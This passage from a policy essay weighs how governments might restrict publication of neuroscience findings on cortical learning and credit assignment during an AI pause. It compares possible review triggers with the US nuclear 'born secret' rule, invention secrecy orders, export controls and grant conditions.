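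Some findings about the steering subsystem are exceptions, however. Byrnes expects that a general AI would need something like an innate curiosity drive, at least early in training, and he places such drives in this subsystem. The Asterisk essay argues that AI developers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored training signals, and that neuroscience may still turn up surprises there. If so, discoveries about the steering subsystem could transfer to AI sooner than discoveries about the cortex.

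### Benson-Tilsen's objections

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who thinks that research towards emulation is harmful by default, debated this with Byrnes in 2026. They agreed that projects aimed at whole human emulation are dangerous. They disagreed about connectomics done for other reasons, though Benson-Tilsen was less sure of the case against it.

One objection was that cortical maps might be more useful to AI developers than Byrnes expects. Human cortex may differ from mouse cortex in ways that suggest new ideas. A published connectome would probably also make it easier to build a partial emulation, which others could enlarge and train. Byrnes replied that a developer would still need to understand the cortex's learning algorithm, and that studies of small samples have probably already measured whatever a large map would reveal about it.

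Benson-Tilsen also doubts that anyone can reliably identify the safe projects. AI safety researchers have often accepted a small increase in AI capabilities for a better understanding of the risks, and Benson-Tilsen thinks the results were bad and that funders failed to foresee this. Some projects are probably safe, in Benson-Tilsen's view, but people who cannot tell which ones should avoid this kind of research altogether. Byrnes thought this was a reason to examine each proposal more sceptically, but not to reject them all.

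Another objection was that some research may be safe only because it avoids the central questions about intelligence, and such research probably won't solve the problem of controlling a very intelligent system either. Byrnes considers the design of reward functions an important exception. Developers can build powerful AI without understanding human motives, so they have little reason to study those motives and somebody else has to do it.

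Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about how long people can delay advanced AI. Byrnes does not expect governments to stop basic AI research worldwide, so he wants to learn as much as possible about human motives before advanced AI arrives. Benson-Tilsen thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay advanced AI substantially, which makes any leak of useful ideas more harmful. An enforced pause would be closer to the world Benson-Tilsen hopes for, so it would strengthen the case for caution. But if the pause is meant to last until emulation is ready, governments cannot avoid connectomes, because building an emulation requires one.

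### Four possible triggers

A trigger is the property of a finding that requires a laboratory to submit it for review. The trigger could be the finding's subject, how abstractly the laboratory states it, a measured gain in machine learning, or the researchers' intent.

The table applies these triggers to five kinds of result. A plasticity curve is a graph of how much a synapse strengthens or weakens under different patterns of activity. A fitted learning rule is a set of equations matched to such data, and the one in the table comes with code that runs it. The scanning method is a new way of imaging brain tissue, published without any findings about the brain.

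| Result | Subject: wiring or learning in the learning subsystem | Abstraction: a rule that others can run | Benchmark: a measured gain in training AI | Intent: an aim of improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cortical connectome | Covered, probably needlessly | Not covered, though others might extract a rule from it | Not covered; there is nothing to test | Depends on who made it |
| Measured plasticity curve | Covered, along with much routine work | Not covered, though others could easily fit a rule to it | Not covered until somebody builds a method from it | Usually not covered |
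| Fitted learning rule with code | Covered | Covered, even if it is useless for AI | Covered only if the test reveals the gain | Not covered if it came from medical research |
| Map of hypothalamic circuits | Not covered, which is mostly right | Not covered unless it includes a usable reward function | Usually not covered | Covered if the aim is safer AI |
| Scanning method | Not covered, though it makes later discoveries easier | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on who made it |

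### Subject matter

A list of subjects is the easiest trigger to apply, because a laboratory knows what it is studying before it has any results. US atomic energy law also defines nuclear information by its subject. But a list that included learning in the cortex would cover a lot of ordinary neuroscience, including research on addiction and memory loss, almost none of which would affect a pause.

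If the list of controlled findings left out the steering subsystem, researchers could publish maps of the hypothalamus without review. The Asterisk essay mentions recent work of this kind from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. Reviewers would have to examine such studies too if the list covered all brain wiring.

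The boundary is hard to draw cleanly, though. A scientist can feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of an admired colleague, but no concept of a colleague is built into the steering subsystem. Byrnes proposes that circuits on the learning side, probably in and around the striatum, learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions and so connect those reactions to learned ideas. A rule that covered the striatum would therefore restrict some of the research on human motives that he most wants. A whole-brain connectome raises a simpler problem because it includes both the hypothalamus and the cortex. The laboratory would have to remove the cortex before publishing or submit the whole map.

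A list of findings about learning would not cover scanning methods. Benson-Tilsen would count that as a serious gap, because scanning would become good enough to copy a piece of cortex before it could copy a whole brain. But better scanning is also one of the things emulation researchers need most, and a new microscope does not by itself reveal a learning rule.

### Level of abstraction

An abstraction trigger would cover a finding once someone could use it without referring to the brain it came from. Researchers could still publish raw images and connection lists freely, but equations or code for changing the weights in a network would need review. Those equations and code are the closest to what an AI developer would want to use.

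The difficulty is that measurements can be very close to equations. Consider the timing rule for synapses, spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If the sending neuron fires t milliseconds before the receiving one, a common model of the increase in the connection's strength is

Δw = A × e^(−t/τ)

where A is the largest possible change and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. With τ = 20, a gap of 10 milliseconds produces about 61 per cent of the largest change, and a gap of 40 produces about 14 per cent. A similar equation with two more numbers describes the weakening that happens when the order is reversed. Anyone who has the published curve can estimate all four numbers in an afternoon. A laboratory could therefore avoid review by publishing the graph without the equation.

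AI makes this easier. *The Closing Window* would let people keep running existing AI systems during a pause, and those systems could search published data for rules that the original laboratory never wrote down. An abstraction trigger would have to cover data from which a competent person, using the AI tools then available, could readily derive a rule. The trigger would then be harder to evade, but it would be less clear when it applied, and it would cover more data as the tools improved.

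It would also cover many rules that are of no use to AI developers, including the timing rule, which is easy to run but performs worse than backpropagation even at recognizing handwritten digits.

### Gain on a benchmark

A trigger based on measured performance avoids restricting useless learning rules. For example, a laboratory might have to submit any method that reached a set level of performance with a third of the usual compute.

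But a neuroscientist who has measured something in a synapse can only find out the gain by turning the measurement into a machine-learning method and training a model with it, which is the step the control is supposed to prevent. If the result is good, the laboratory has code for a more efficient AI, and everyone involved knows that it works. The experiment might also count as Restricted Research under Article VIII, so the laboratory might have to break one rule to find out whether another applied.

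The experiment need not use much compute. Scher cites an estimate that developers used fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP, for around half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in about 17 hours, and the total is a tenth of the draft treaty's reporting threshold.

Small tests can also mislead, because a method's gain can change with scale. Scher notes that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. A trigger based on small tests would restrict some worthless methods and could miss one as valuable as the transformer. Larger tests would be more reliable, but running them would come closer to building the more capable AI that the pause forbids.

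The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose the trigger is a threefold saving and a new method needs 10²⁰ FLOP. The saving is 2.5-fold against a well-tuned standard method that needs 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the laboratory can publish, but fourfold against a badly tuned one that needs 4 × 10²⁰, so it cannot. Researchers usually have an incentive to exaggerate the gain from a new method, but under this trigger, those who wanted to publish would have an incentive to understate it.

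Benson-Tilsen has suggested a related test, which would ban a system if other researchers can move it to a different field and it still works well. This test does not require measuring a saving in compute, and it would help separate general methods from specific applications. But somebody would still have to build the system and try it.

A test based on compute savings would also miss a learning rule that saved no operations but worked across scattered, unmonitored machines. Article VIII already treats such methods as a separate danger, and a control on neuroscience should too.

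### Intent

Grant applications, company plans and job advertisements show researchers' aims before they have results. Flourish, the startup that wants to find the brain's core algorithm, would be easy to identify. A hospital laboratory studying epilepsy would not need to submit anything.

But a discovery is equally useful to AI developers whatever its discoverers intended. If Flourish and the hospital produced the same connectome, a rule triggered by intent would restrict only Flourish's copy. The hospital could also find an important learning rule by accident and publish it freely.

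Stated aims are also unreliable. Chen and Macosko suggest that their account of cell types might inform the design of AI models, and a strict reviewer could take that as an aim of improving AI, although the paper is a review of brain anatomy. Someone mapping the hypothalamus to make AI more compassionate would have a clearer connection to AI, yet Byrnes especially wants that work done. He says that nearly all the researchers he knows of who work on the most dangerous new kinds of AI describe their work in terms that suggest safety. He thinks most of them are sincere, so penalties for lying would not help much.

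Benson-Tilsen has suggested asking researchers why their work is promising and requiring reasons specific to one application. This might reveal more than a declaration of good intentions, but researchers would soon learn what to write. The draft treaty mostly avoids having to judge intentions by presuming that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to create superintelligence.

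Intent is more useful for deciding which laboratories to watch. Scher would more closely monitor organisations whose legitimate work resembles restricted research, or which have the expertise and resources to do such research. Officials could do the same in neuroscience without making the duty to submit a finding depend on anyone's motives.

### A narrower definition

The most practical definition would combine a narrow subject with a test of abstraction. A laboratory would have to submit a result if the answer to all three of these questions was yes:

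1. Does it describe how connections change in the cortex, striatum, cerebellum or hippocampus?
2. Does it explain how a connection gets information about its effect on later results, beyond the activity of the two neurons it joins?
3. Could a competent programmer simulate the process from the paper and its data?

The second question is about credit assignment, which seems the most likely source of a large discovery. Neuroscientists could answer it without training an AI model. If officials needed to measure the gain, they could do so in a secure facility after the laboratory submitted the result.

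This definition would exempt the raw connectome, the hypothalamic map and the scanning method from review. It would also exempt an ordinary plasticity curve, but not one that showed how a signal from elsewhere in the brain determined whether each synapse strengthened or weakened. A fitted rule with code would need review only if it addressed credit assignment. Some useless theories would still need review, and laboratories would disagree about borderline cases, but far fewer papers would need review than if the decision depended on subject alone.

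However, the definition would miss discoveries about architecture and training signals. It would have missed Hubel and Wiesel's work on the cat's visual cortex, which described how cells responded, not how connections changed. A benchmark trigger would also have missed their work, because the gains in image recognition came decades later. A broader definition could include any description of how cortical circuits are arranged, but it would cover much of what anatomists publish, including the connectomes that emulation researchers need.

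## Classifying a discovery from the moment it is made

A control on findings needs a start time as well as a definition of what it covers. Most secret information in the US government becomes secret when an official classifies it, which officials can do only if the government owns or controls the information or had it produced. But nuclear information within a category that Congress defined in 1946 is secret as soon as it exists, whoever produces it, and stays secret until officials release it.

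### How the nuclear category works

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 called the category Restricted Data. The 1954 Act, which is still in force, defines it as all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy

The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

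Congress nearly chose a narrower rule. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, separated basic science, which anyone could publish, from the techniques for applying it. While the senators were drafting, General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, leaked news of Soviet spying. According to a study by Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, appended to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the news made the senators more cautious and they abandoned the distinction, which he calls unworkable. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, says that Restricted Data might never have existed without the leak.

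Neither Act contains the phrase "born secret" or "born classified". According to Hewlett, the Atomic Energy Commission, which administered the law until 1975, adopted the idea as a working assumption because the definition left it little choice. The bomb project had already kept all this information secret, so the Commission inherited hundreds of thousands of documents that it had to review before anyone could publish them. The Commission took more than a year to release a substantial amount.

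The current procedure is in Part 1045 of the federal energy regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). It works roughly like this:

1. Anyone who writes a document that might contain Restricted Data protects it as if it did.
2. A trained reviewer compares it with a classification guide, which lists topics and gives the status of each. If the author wants to publish, the Department of Energy does the review.
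3. If no guide covers the topic, the document goes to the department's Director of Classification, who has 30 days to say whether existing guidance applies and 90 days to decide about new information.
4. Until then, everyone treats the document as at least Secret, the middle of three levels.

The director weighs seven criteria, including how widely known the information is, whether it would help other countries or terrorists get nuclear weapons, and whether publication would benefit public debate or the economy. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information. Officials also cannot use secrecy to hide mistakes or restrain competition, and they presume that basic science, including biology and mathematics, is unclassified. So although new nuclear information is described as "born secret", it is only provisionally secret.

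Restricted Data has no expiry date. Officials must review their classification guides at least every five years, and anyone can propose that they declassify something, but a leak does not automatically declassify the leaked information. A House bill that led to the 1954 Act would have ended secrecy after three years unless officials specifically found that it was still necessary, but Congress dropped that clause.

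The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May, would end Part 1045 in July 2031 unless the department extended it. Serious objections could have forced the department to withdraw the rule. The definition in the Act would remain even if Part 1045 expired.

To see Restricted Data, a person needs a background investigation and a reason to know the information. The penalties for disclosing it depend on intent. In 1954, the maximum was death or life imprisonment for someone who meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country. A lesser offence requires only reason to believe that disclosure would do either. In an article reprinted with the House committee's report, the law professor Mary Cheh considered this standard very easy to meet. An insider who knowingly passed data to an unauthorised person faced a $2,500 fine, whatever the motive. In 2004, the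 Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" and Other Federal Security Controls* listed the penalties as any term of years in prison, a $100,000 fine, or both, and no longer included the death penalty. The government can also ask a court to prevent a disclosure.

### Whether the rule covers private work

The first dispute over private work began before the 1946 Act. In the autumn of 1945, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars on how the atomic bomb worked. They had worked on radar during the war and had no access to the bomb project, so they used prewar papers and the government's published account. They turned their notes into a book and sent it to the War Department (Wellerstein, 2012, *A tale of openness and secrecy*). One chapter explained that a bomb could work by implosion, in which its core is squeezed evenly from all sides. The Nagasaki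 bomb used this design, and even the word "implosion" was secret.

Two reviewers at Los Alamos immediately saw that they could ask the authors to cut everything about how to assemble a bomb, but that a more specific objection would reveal which of the authors' ideas was right. The reviewers advised the government to say nothing. Groves insisted that the authors remove the section, and they agreed. By then they had sent out 30 or 40 copies of their material, and their publisher had apparently lost the list of recipients. The government declassified implosion in 1951, after the Soviet Union had shown that it could use the method too.

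Officials never fully settled whether "all data" included data from people like these. In 1947 the Attorney General thought Congress had probably meant to include private work, but suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin" to remove any doubt. Congress did not add them. The question hardly mattered in the 1950s because the Commission had contracts or access agreements with almost everyone doing sensitive work.

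In 1960, several companies became interested in gas centrifuges, which might allow someone to enrich uranium in a small, easily hidden plant. The Commission's staff later drafted a regulation, Part 26, that would have required a permit to share privately produced Restricted Data. A Justice Department lawyer objected that Congress would have said so explicitly if it had intended such a drastic step. The New York City Bar Association thought the regulation lacked a sound basis in the Act and violated free speech. When the Commission's lawyers made the definitions more precise to meet complaints of vagueness, other staff objected that the new definitions would fail to cover some secrets. The commissioners shelved the regulation in 1969, after five years of work.

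In Part 1045, the department now claims the power, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can use it, personally and in writing, and the department must then publish a notice. This procedure is hard to reconcile with the Act, because if the Act's definition covers private work, an invention is secret before the Secretary has heard of it. No court has finally decided whether the government has this power, because the 1979 case against *The Progressive* magazine ended before the appeals court ruled.

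### The private inventions it has reached

The clearest case is SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. The Australian company Silex Systems began developing it in 1992, and the American company USEC bought rights to it in 1996. In June 2001 the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* announced that parts of the process were Restricted Data. The notice named the companies and the process but gave no technical details.

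Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, reported in *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) that the owners did not contest the decision. They would have had little to gain from a fight, because an enrichment company needs government licences. The newsletter published a correction to its later claim that SILEX was the only case of its kind. The department's director of classification had told Secrecy News of at least one other, involving a technology similar to AVLIS, which uses lasers to separate isotopes in a vapour. A former director remembered that the government had also considered some of KMS Fusion's work classified in the early 1970s. Both men were speaking from memory, so there may be more cases.

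In late 1969, KMS Industries, a Michigan research company, approached the Commission about using short laser pulses to heat pellets of fusion fuel, which had possible uses in designing hydrogen bombs. With Part 26 shelved, the Commission went back to an older method, the no-cost contract, under which a company received no money but accepted the government's security rules.

The company continued its work, forming KMS Fusion in 1971, and on 1 May 1974 its researchers produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States, according to a 1978 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

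Officials have more often asked inventors to report their own work. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice telling anyone working on isotope separation to report a process once they had demonstrated it, so that officials could advise them on classification. Inventors could more easily tell when they had demonstrated a process than when an idea had become Restricted Data.

### How laser fusion became partly open

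Laser fusion is an example of a civilian science that developed partly under this rule. Researchers try to compress a pellet of hydrogen fuel with lasers until the atoms fuse and release energy. Weapons scientists thought of it almost as soon as the laser was invented in 1960, and the Livermore weapons laboratory began a secret programme in 1963. By 1968, according to the activist magazine Science for the People, Soviet and French laser research was ahead of American work. The United States increased its funding tenfold and had declassified parts of the field by 1971 to encourage research.

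Officials could do this because they could divide the field into parts. In direct drive, the lasers hit the pellet itself. In indirect drive, they heat a small metal container called a hohlraum, which fills with X-rays that compress the pellet. Indirect drive is closer to how a hydrogen bomb works, and hohlraum designs stayed secret until the early 1990s. The blog post *KMS Fusion* (2015) recounts how a German scientist described the design in the late 1980s to show that American secrecy had failed. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the secrecy outlasted the government's lead.

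Laser fusion is now a commercial field. In 2022, the National Ignition Facility at Livermore got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers delivered. In June 2026, the Department of Energy approved an early power-plant design by the company Xcimer (Nuclear News, *DOE approves Xcimer's laser fusion power plant design*, 2026). Part 1045 presumes that fusion research using magnets to confine the fuel is unclassified, but it still has no such presumption for research using lasers.

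Emulation research would be harder to divide into classified and open parts. A fusion company could work on lasers and direct drive without knowing how to design a hohlraum, but an emulation that learns has to reproduce whatever the cortex does to assign credit. Many emulation researchers would therefore need the finding that officials would most want to withhold.

### A draft for learning algorithms

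The last column below is a draft that adapts the nuclear rule to neuroscience, using the narrow definition based on credit assignment.

| Clause | Nuclear rule | Draft for learning algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | All data concerning weapons, special nuclear material or its use for energy | Any new finding that explains how the brain's learning subsystem assigns credit, in enough detail for a competent programmer to simulate it |
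| Combinations | Unclassified facts can become classified when someone puts them together | The same |
| Origin | Officials interpret "all data" to include private work | The law explicitly covers everyone in the country, whoever pays for the work |
| Status before review | Secret | Secret |
| Reporting | Inventors report within 180 days or apply for a patent | Laboratories report within 30 days |
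| Decision | Officials weigh seven criteria and release the information if there is significant doubt; the Secretary signs for private work and publishes a notice | The same, but the criteria concern the pause, medicine and emulation |
| Release | No expiry; guides reviewed every five years | Secrecy ends after three years unless officials renew it |
| Access | Clearance and a need to know | The same, with places for emulation researchers |
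| Penalties | Heaviest for intent to harm; lighter for reason to believe that harm will follow | The same, but the harm is helping someone get round the pause |

The word "new" is essential to the draft definition. In 1946 the government was already keeping the information in its category secret, whereas scientists have already published many theories of how the cortex assigns credit, and some would fit the definition. Even with older work exempt, theorists would go on proposing learning rules, most of them wrong. A bad bomb design is still data concerning the design of weapons, so a law copied from that definition would also make a graduate student's mistaken theory of the cortex secret. Officials could limit the law to findings supported by measurements of a real brain, but then a theorist who guessed correctly could publish.

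The clause on combinations would stop a laboratory from avoiding review by publishing a learning rule in two halves. It would also cover a review article that combined a plasticity curve and a wiring diagram from older papers. An AI system could combine them in the same way when answering a question. The system might not identify the result as secret, and the person asking might not know that it was.

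Explicit statutory wording would settle what Congress meant, a question the Atomic Energy Commission and its critics argued over in the 1960s, but it would not bind a laboratory abroad. The SILEX decision applied to an Australian invention, but an American company had already bought rights to it. Other members of a coalition would need similar laws, and a laboratory outside the coalition could publish freely.

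It is hard to say when a learning rule begins to exist. A laboratory may spend months fitting equations to its recordings and showing each version to students, collaborators and others at weekly meetings. By the time somebody realised that the latest version explained credit assignment, earlier ones would be on computers in several countries. The Pennsylvania scientists had the same problem with a few dozen paper copies. A better starting point would be the first simulation in which the rule successfully trains a network, much like the demonstration in the Commission's 1972 notice. The finding would then be secret from that test onward, before any review, and the 30 days for reporting it would have a clear start.

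The rule against classifying information when there is significant doubt would lead officials to release almost every finding. Most findings about the cortex will probably do nothing for AI, and a reviewer who has only a paper to read will nearly always have significant doubt. The presumption that biology is unclassified also favors release. If Congress removed both protections, officials could withhold any interesting theory of learning. A better compromise would be to let officials keep a submitted finding secret for 90 days while they tested it in a secure facility, then release it unless the test showed a large gain for AI.

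The public notice could also help AI developers. The SILEX notice revealed little, because the companies' work on laser enrichment was already known. But if the government announced that it had classified a named laboratory's work on credit assignment, every AI developer would learn that somebody had probably solved the problem, and whom to hire. Officials could instead publish a yearly count without names, but outsiders would then have less chance to notice abuse.

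**Release.** The three-year limit on secrecy revives the clause that Congress rejected in the 1950s. Officials would have to justify keeping information secret for longer, whereas under the nuclear rule it stays secret unless someone acts to release it.

The no-cost contract is a useful precedent because KMS kept working under it. A government could offer emulation laboratories access to withheld findings, and perhaps computing time, if they accepted its security rules. But the laboratories would have to agree. Flourish might accept, since it could keep its discoveries private anyway. Astera might refuse because it wants to publish everything. The Commission's own lawyers also doubted that the government should regulate people by negotiating with them.

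**Penalties.** A neuroscientist who sincerely thought a finding was useless for AI would have no reason to believe that publishing it would weaken the pause. Under the usual intent requirement, prosecutors would therefore struggle to convict anyone whom officials had not already warned. The born-secret rule's automatic secrecy would then add little to a duty to report and a power to order secrecy. Congress could punish publication regardless of belief, but scientists would then risk prison for failing to foresee that a finding would become useful for AI.

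### Where the two fields differ

Even the nuclear rule worked as well as it did because of conditions that neuroscience mostly lacks, including a fairly clear boundary between open and restricted research. In 1948 the Commission opened research in the physical and biological sciences that did not involve fission, weapons or elements above atomic number 90. A chemist knows an element's atomic number before starting an experiment, but a neuroscientist studying memory may not know whether the results will explain credit assignment. The nuclear boundary also became less clear over time, as companies developing centrifuges and lasers for other purposes found they had come close to a weapons secret.

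The scarcity of bomb materials also reinforced nuclear secrecy. Someone who read about implosion in 1946 still needed plutonium to build a bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, argued for controlling materials more than knowledge, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty took much the same approach.

Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI. If a discovery doubled training efficiency, limits on chips would still prevent most of the harm after a leak. If it improved efficiency a hundredfold, sixteen unmonitored H100s could match a prohibited training run in a week, and only secrecy would prevent this. Limits on chips would therefore be least effective for the discoveries that a government most wanted to withhold.

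The number of people involved also affects whether a discovery can be kept secret. In April 1940, American scientists agreed among themselves to stop publishing work that might help Germany build a bomb. The group was small enough for this to work, but its small size also made its silence easier to notice. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading scientists were no longer appearing in the journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging work on a uranium bomb. Neuroscience has far more laboratories, so one missing paper would attract less attention, but many more people would have to keep quiet. If a well-known group stopped publishing on learning soon after a promising result, its rivals would probably notice.

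The US government also owned nearly all the early nuclear work. Staff on the wartime project had to sign over the rights to their inventions, and in the 1950s the Commission's contracts covered almost everyone who produced Restricted Data. Officials therefore did not seriously have to apply the law to private inventors for more than a decade, and when they did, they soon had doubts about it. A control on learning algorithms would have to cover private work from the start, since much of what the new office handled would come from universities, charities and companies, many of them used to publishing.

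The last difference is the ability to recognise a secret. The Pennsylvania scientists did not know that implosion was secret, but the reviewers did, because Los Alamos had already built the bomb and their guides covered the topic. Even so, people who handle nuclear documents sometimes need help spotting secrets that nobody has marked, and the Department of Energy has a booklet for this, *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*.

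Nobody could write such a booklet for the cortex yet. "Credit assignment" and "plasticity" appear in thousands of harmless papers, and no government laboratory has a working cortical algorithm to compare with a new one. The first guide would be nearly empty, and officials would have to build up their knowledge by testing what laboratories sent them.

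## Other legal powers and the limits set by free speech

No law makes findings about the cortex secret as soon as they are made. Until Congress passed one, a government that wanted to stop the publication of such a finding would have to use powers designed for other purposes. The table shows how four of these powers would apply to a difficult case, the preprint, which is a paper that scientists post online before a journal has reviewed it.

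| Power | Trigger | Whom it binds | Would it stop a neuroscience preprint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification by executive order | An official decides that disclosure would damage national security | People handling information that the government owns, controls or had produced | Not if the work was private; rarely if it was federally funded basic research |
| Invention secrecy order | A patent application worries a defence agency | The applicant and others who learn of the order | Only if the laboratory had applied for a patent first |
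| Export controls | Someone sends listed technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national | Anyone in the United States | No, because published research is exempt |
| Conditions on grants and contracts | A laboratory accepts the money | The recipient | Only if the terms included a review before publication |

### Classification and the 1985 directive

Ordinary classification does not cover private work by companies such as Flourish. It is less clear whether it covers federally funded work at universities. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that governs classification, a grant recipient who discovers something that may need to be secret must protect the information and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. But the order also forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

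During a pause, officials could argue that a major discovery about credit assignment was clearly related to national security. But they would need evidence that it helped AI, and usually nobody would have that evidence before testing the method.

National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, favours openness more strongly. It covers federally funded fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, agencies should classify the research, and they should decide whether to do so before awarding the money. The directive rules out other restrictions on reporting unclassified results unless a statute provides for them.

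The directive therefore blocks a compromise in which an agency leaves neuroscience unclassified but asks laboratories to withhold certain results. The Bush administration confirmed in 2001 that the directive was still in effect. But it is only presidential policy, so a president could withdraw it without Congress, and Congress could override it by law.

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, does not mention the directive. Its list of critical technologies includes neurotechnologies, brain-computer interfaces, brain-like computer chips and continual learning in AI. The list sets priorities for American research and imposes no restrictions, so for now neuroscientists working in these areas are more likely to receive funding because of it than to have to keep their work secret.

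### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act applies to private work, which makes it the closest existing power to the born-secret rule. The Patent Office screens applications and refers sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency head decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must order the applicant to keep the invention secret. Anyone who breaks the order risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

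The Patent Office notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (USPTO, 2025) describes three types of secrecy order. One mainly prevents unlawful exports and leaves the inventor fairly free to use the technology. Another makes the inventor treat the application like any other classified document, and the third covers everything else. An order lasts for a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor can petition to have it lifted, but the Patent Office forwards the petition to the appropriate defence agency for a decision. The office expects about five petitions a year.

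The inventor can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. In the talk *Your patent sucks*, patent attorney Hansen (2026) says that an inventor can sue only for compensation, not to have the order lifted, and that it is hard to prove what an unsold invention would have earned.

The counts below for 2020 to 2024 come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The 2025 counts are less reliable. Hansen gives the total and the number of private inventors, and *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page that was later updated, gives the orders issued and lifted. But the two sources agree with each other and with the 2024 total.

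| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In effect at year's end | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |
| 2025 | 102 | 30 | 6,543 | 18 |

Over the six years, about one in eight new orders applied to a private inventor whose work had no government support. Most of the others applied to inventions from government laboratories and contractors, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as "the government silencing itself". The federation suggested in 2013 that the orders on private inventors might be open to challenge under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, but it knew of no such case.

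A neuroscience laboratory could avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. It might have little reason to apply, because US law bars patents on laws of nature and abstract ideas, and a learning rule measured in the cortex could count as either. A company might patent a machine-learning method based on the rule, but if it had already published a preprint, a secrecy order would come too late. This happened in 1987, when the Army obtained an order on a way of proving one's identity without revealing a secret. The Israeli inventors had already presented the method at conferences, and the government soon withdrew the order.

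### Export controls

US export controls cover information as well as goods. If a scientist in Boston explains a controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same laboratory, the law treats the conversation as an export to China. This is called a deemed export, and it may require a licence.

However, the Commerce Department's export rules exempt published information, fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, and manuscripts sent to journals. Export controls would therefore miss the laboratories that a control on publication is meant to cover. Astera, which plans to release everything, would need no licence. Flourish might need one to discuss an unpublished discovery with a foreign employee, if the government had put that kind of technology on its control list.

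A laboratory can also lose the exemption by agreeing to keep its results secret, since it no longer intends to publish them. If a university agreed to a government request to withhold a controlled finding, it might need licences for the foreign students who had worked on it.

Space research shows how export rules can affect a science without banning publication. In 1999 the government moved satellites to the State Department's stricter arms-export rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, some academic researchers complained that this limited their conference talks, campus research and work with foreigners. In 2002 the State Department exempted some work with allied countries, but researchers still could not share the information with colleagues from any other country.

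The Commerce Department has considered controls on neurotechnology. In 2018 Congress authorised the department to restrict exports of emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security then requested comments on 14 broad categories in its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). The notice listed brain-computer interfaces as a category and "neurotech" under biotechnology, but it mentioned "brain modelling" only as an example under neural networks and deep learning. It imposed no controls, and the bureau wrote that it did not want to extend its authority to fundamental research.

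The second notice, by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), dealt only with brain-computer interfaces. About 13 comments on the earlier notice had discussed them. Several commenters warned that broad controls would slow medical research or drive companies abroad, and some wanted the United States to act only with its allies. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Could Harm Innovation, Use of Brain-Computer Tech, BIS Hears* (2022) reported that Blackrock Neurotech, which makes brain implants, asked the bureau not to restrict devices for rehabilitation.

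The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) followed this with a two-day conference, but Neurotech Reports, an industry publication, says the bureau has still not issued a final rule on brain-computer interfaces. The bureau can already block some sales because of who the buyer is. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes a $1.7 million penalty against a US company that, without a licence, sold restricted Chinese buyers equipment for recording from animals' neurons.

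A broader rule may be coming. *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reported in June that the bureau had sent the White House a rule on "Critical Technologies Controls". The rule's public description named no particular technology. Even if the final text lists brain models, preprints will remain exempt unless the bureau also narrows the exemption for published research.

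### Conditions on grants and contracts

An agency can ask for more control over publication when it pays for the research. The Defense Department's research contracts often give it the right to review results before publication. In 2002 the department drafted a rule that would have made researchers get approval before discussing or publishing any of its unclassified research, but it withdrew the draft after universities objected.

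Recent conditions on federal research funding mostly concern researchers' foreign partners. In 2026 the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) told certain universities to audit their foreign collaborations by 31 August to remain eligible for funding. The department also reviews the security risks of fundamental research proposals before funding them (Department of War, 2026). According to the Association of American Universities, it cannot fund universities that do fundamental research with certain listed foreign organisations. The White House strategy calls for automated vetting of proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects.

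A government could use the same procedures to find projects on credit assignment and add a review clause to their grants. This would be quick and would cover much of academic neuroscience. But it would not bind laboratories that used only private money, and an agency could not easily add the clause to existing grants.

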